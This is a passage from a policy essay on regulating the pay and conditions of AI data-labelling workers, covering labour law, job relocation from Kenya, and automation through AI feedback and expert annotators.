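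A developer also has cheaper ways to get accurate labels. The ImageNet team had several people judge each picture and used the majority's answer. If three workers at $1.50 an hour produce a more reliable label than one at $5, the developer saves money by hiring the three and has no quality reason to raise anyone's pay. The data-quality argument supports realistic deadlines, clear instructions and bonuses for difficult tasks. It supports a living wage much less well, so reformers would do better to defend that wage as fair to the workers.

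### Labour law, and the length of the AI rulebook

Some critics would leave data-labour duties to labour law. Labour ministries have inspectors and courts, while an AI regulator may have no expertise in matters such as overtime. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, partly agree. They compare the present approach of bringing one lawsuit at a time to whack-a-mole. They want countries to enforce their existing labour laws on digital work and write new ones for data labelling, and regional bodies such as the African Union to adopt binding rules.

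Labour law should decide who counts as an employee and what the minimum wage is. But a labour inspector in Nairobi needs to know which firms label data, for whom and at what price, and AI developers have this information or can ask for it. AI rules could require developers to supply it without giving AI regulators any power over wages.

Others object that AI rules already contain too much. The EU has postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. When it narrowed the due diligence directive, it cited a report that called the framework "a major source of regulatory burden". Legislators who have just spent months cutting obligations are unlikely to welcome new ones.

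This is a good objection to putting a complete due diligence system into an AI law, which would duplicate the directive for the largest companies. It is much less convincing against a few lines about vendors and pay, because a company that already has to describe its labelling procedures must have talked to whoever did the labelling. Smaller developers might struggle to trace subcontractors, but legislators could exempt them or require only the first vendor's name.

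### Would the jobs move elsewhere?

Countries have reason to worry that higher standards could lead to job losses. After content moderators in Kenya organised, Meta moved the work to Ghana, which left more than 180 workers without recourse, according to GIZ. A Kenyan minimum rate for annotation might also lead companies to move that work abroad.

A duty on the client would reduce this danger, because it would apply wherever the client sent the work. A developer that had to report wages in Kenya would also have to report them in Ghana. GIZ suggests that supplier countries also agree on minimum standards, so that they stop competing by weakening their laws.

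A client facing such a duty could move the work to another country, but it could also order fewer labels, automate the task or avoid poor countries altogether because checking conditions there takes too much effort. The number of jobs lost would depend on the task and the size of the raise. An extra $2 an hour would have increased OpenAI's bill under its contract with Sama by 16%, which a company of that value could easily have afforded. A start-up paying a cent per picture to label millions of them might abandon the project if the price rose.

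The workers may disagree about whether the risk is worth taking, because some depend on the job more than others. GIGA, a German research institute, describes annotation as the main livelihood of some highly educated people in collapsing economies, and as a supplementary income for women who otherwise work informally. A Venezuelan engineer who supports a family by labelling data may be less able to risk losing the work for the sake of a better rule than someone who does it for pocket money.

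### AI feedback and expert annotators

A final objection is that the workforce is changing too quickly to regulate. AI models can now do much of the work that people once did on Mechanical Turk. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli found that ChatGPT labelled tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, at about a thirtieth of the cost, and models have improved considerably since.

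They can also replace people who rate chatbot answers. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic published in 2022, the developer writes down principles, a model uses them to judge which of two answers is less harmful, and the developer trains the chatbot on those judgements. This spares workers in Nairobi from having to judge those violent or abusive answers themselves. Anthropic still used human ratings for helpfulness in that work, but a developer can automate many of those too.

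GIZ replied in 2026 that synthetic data still needs people to validate and refine it. That is true of much current work, but it doesn't guarantee anyone a job, since one person can check a small sample drawn from a million machine-made labels. Du and Okolo welcome automation where it spares people harmful material, and suggest that software could blur disturbing images before workers see them. They don't think automation excuses companies from treating the remaining workers fairly.

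The evidence on demand for human annotation in 2026 is mixed. Mechanical Turk closed, and Sama announced more than 1,100 redundancies, though it blamed the loss of Meta's contract, not automation. But noyb estimated that Outlier, which looks for graduates and specialists, had hundreds of thousands of workers. Silva found that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offered human annotation through their cloud services, which suggests there was demand for it.

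Expert work can pay far better than drawing boxes around cars, and a physicist who earns $50 an hour correcting a chatbot's proofs has little need for a minimum wage. But a degree doesn't guarantee good terms, since Outlier's workers still compete for tasks and wait without pay. Sanjay and colleagues also list red teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into dangerous or abusive answers, among the newer kinds of data work. It can expose a well-paid specialist to the same kind of material that Sama's workers read.

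Legislators can allow for these changes by basing duties on working conditions rather than a list of tasks. A rule that covered anyone paid for judgements that a developer uses in training or testing would include the physicist, the labeller and workers in whatever jobs replace theirs. Developers that already pay and protect these workers well would have little to do beyond the paperwork. If automation removed most of the human work, the duty would shrink too.
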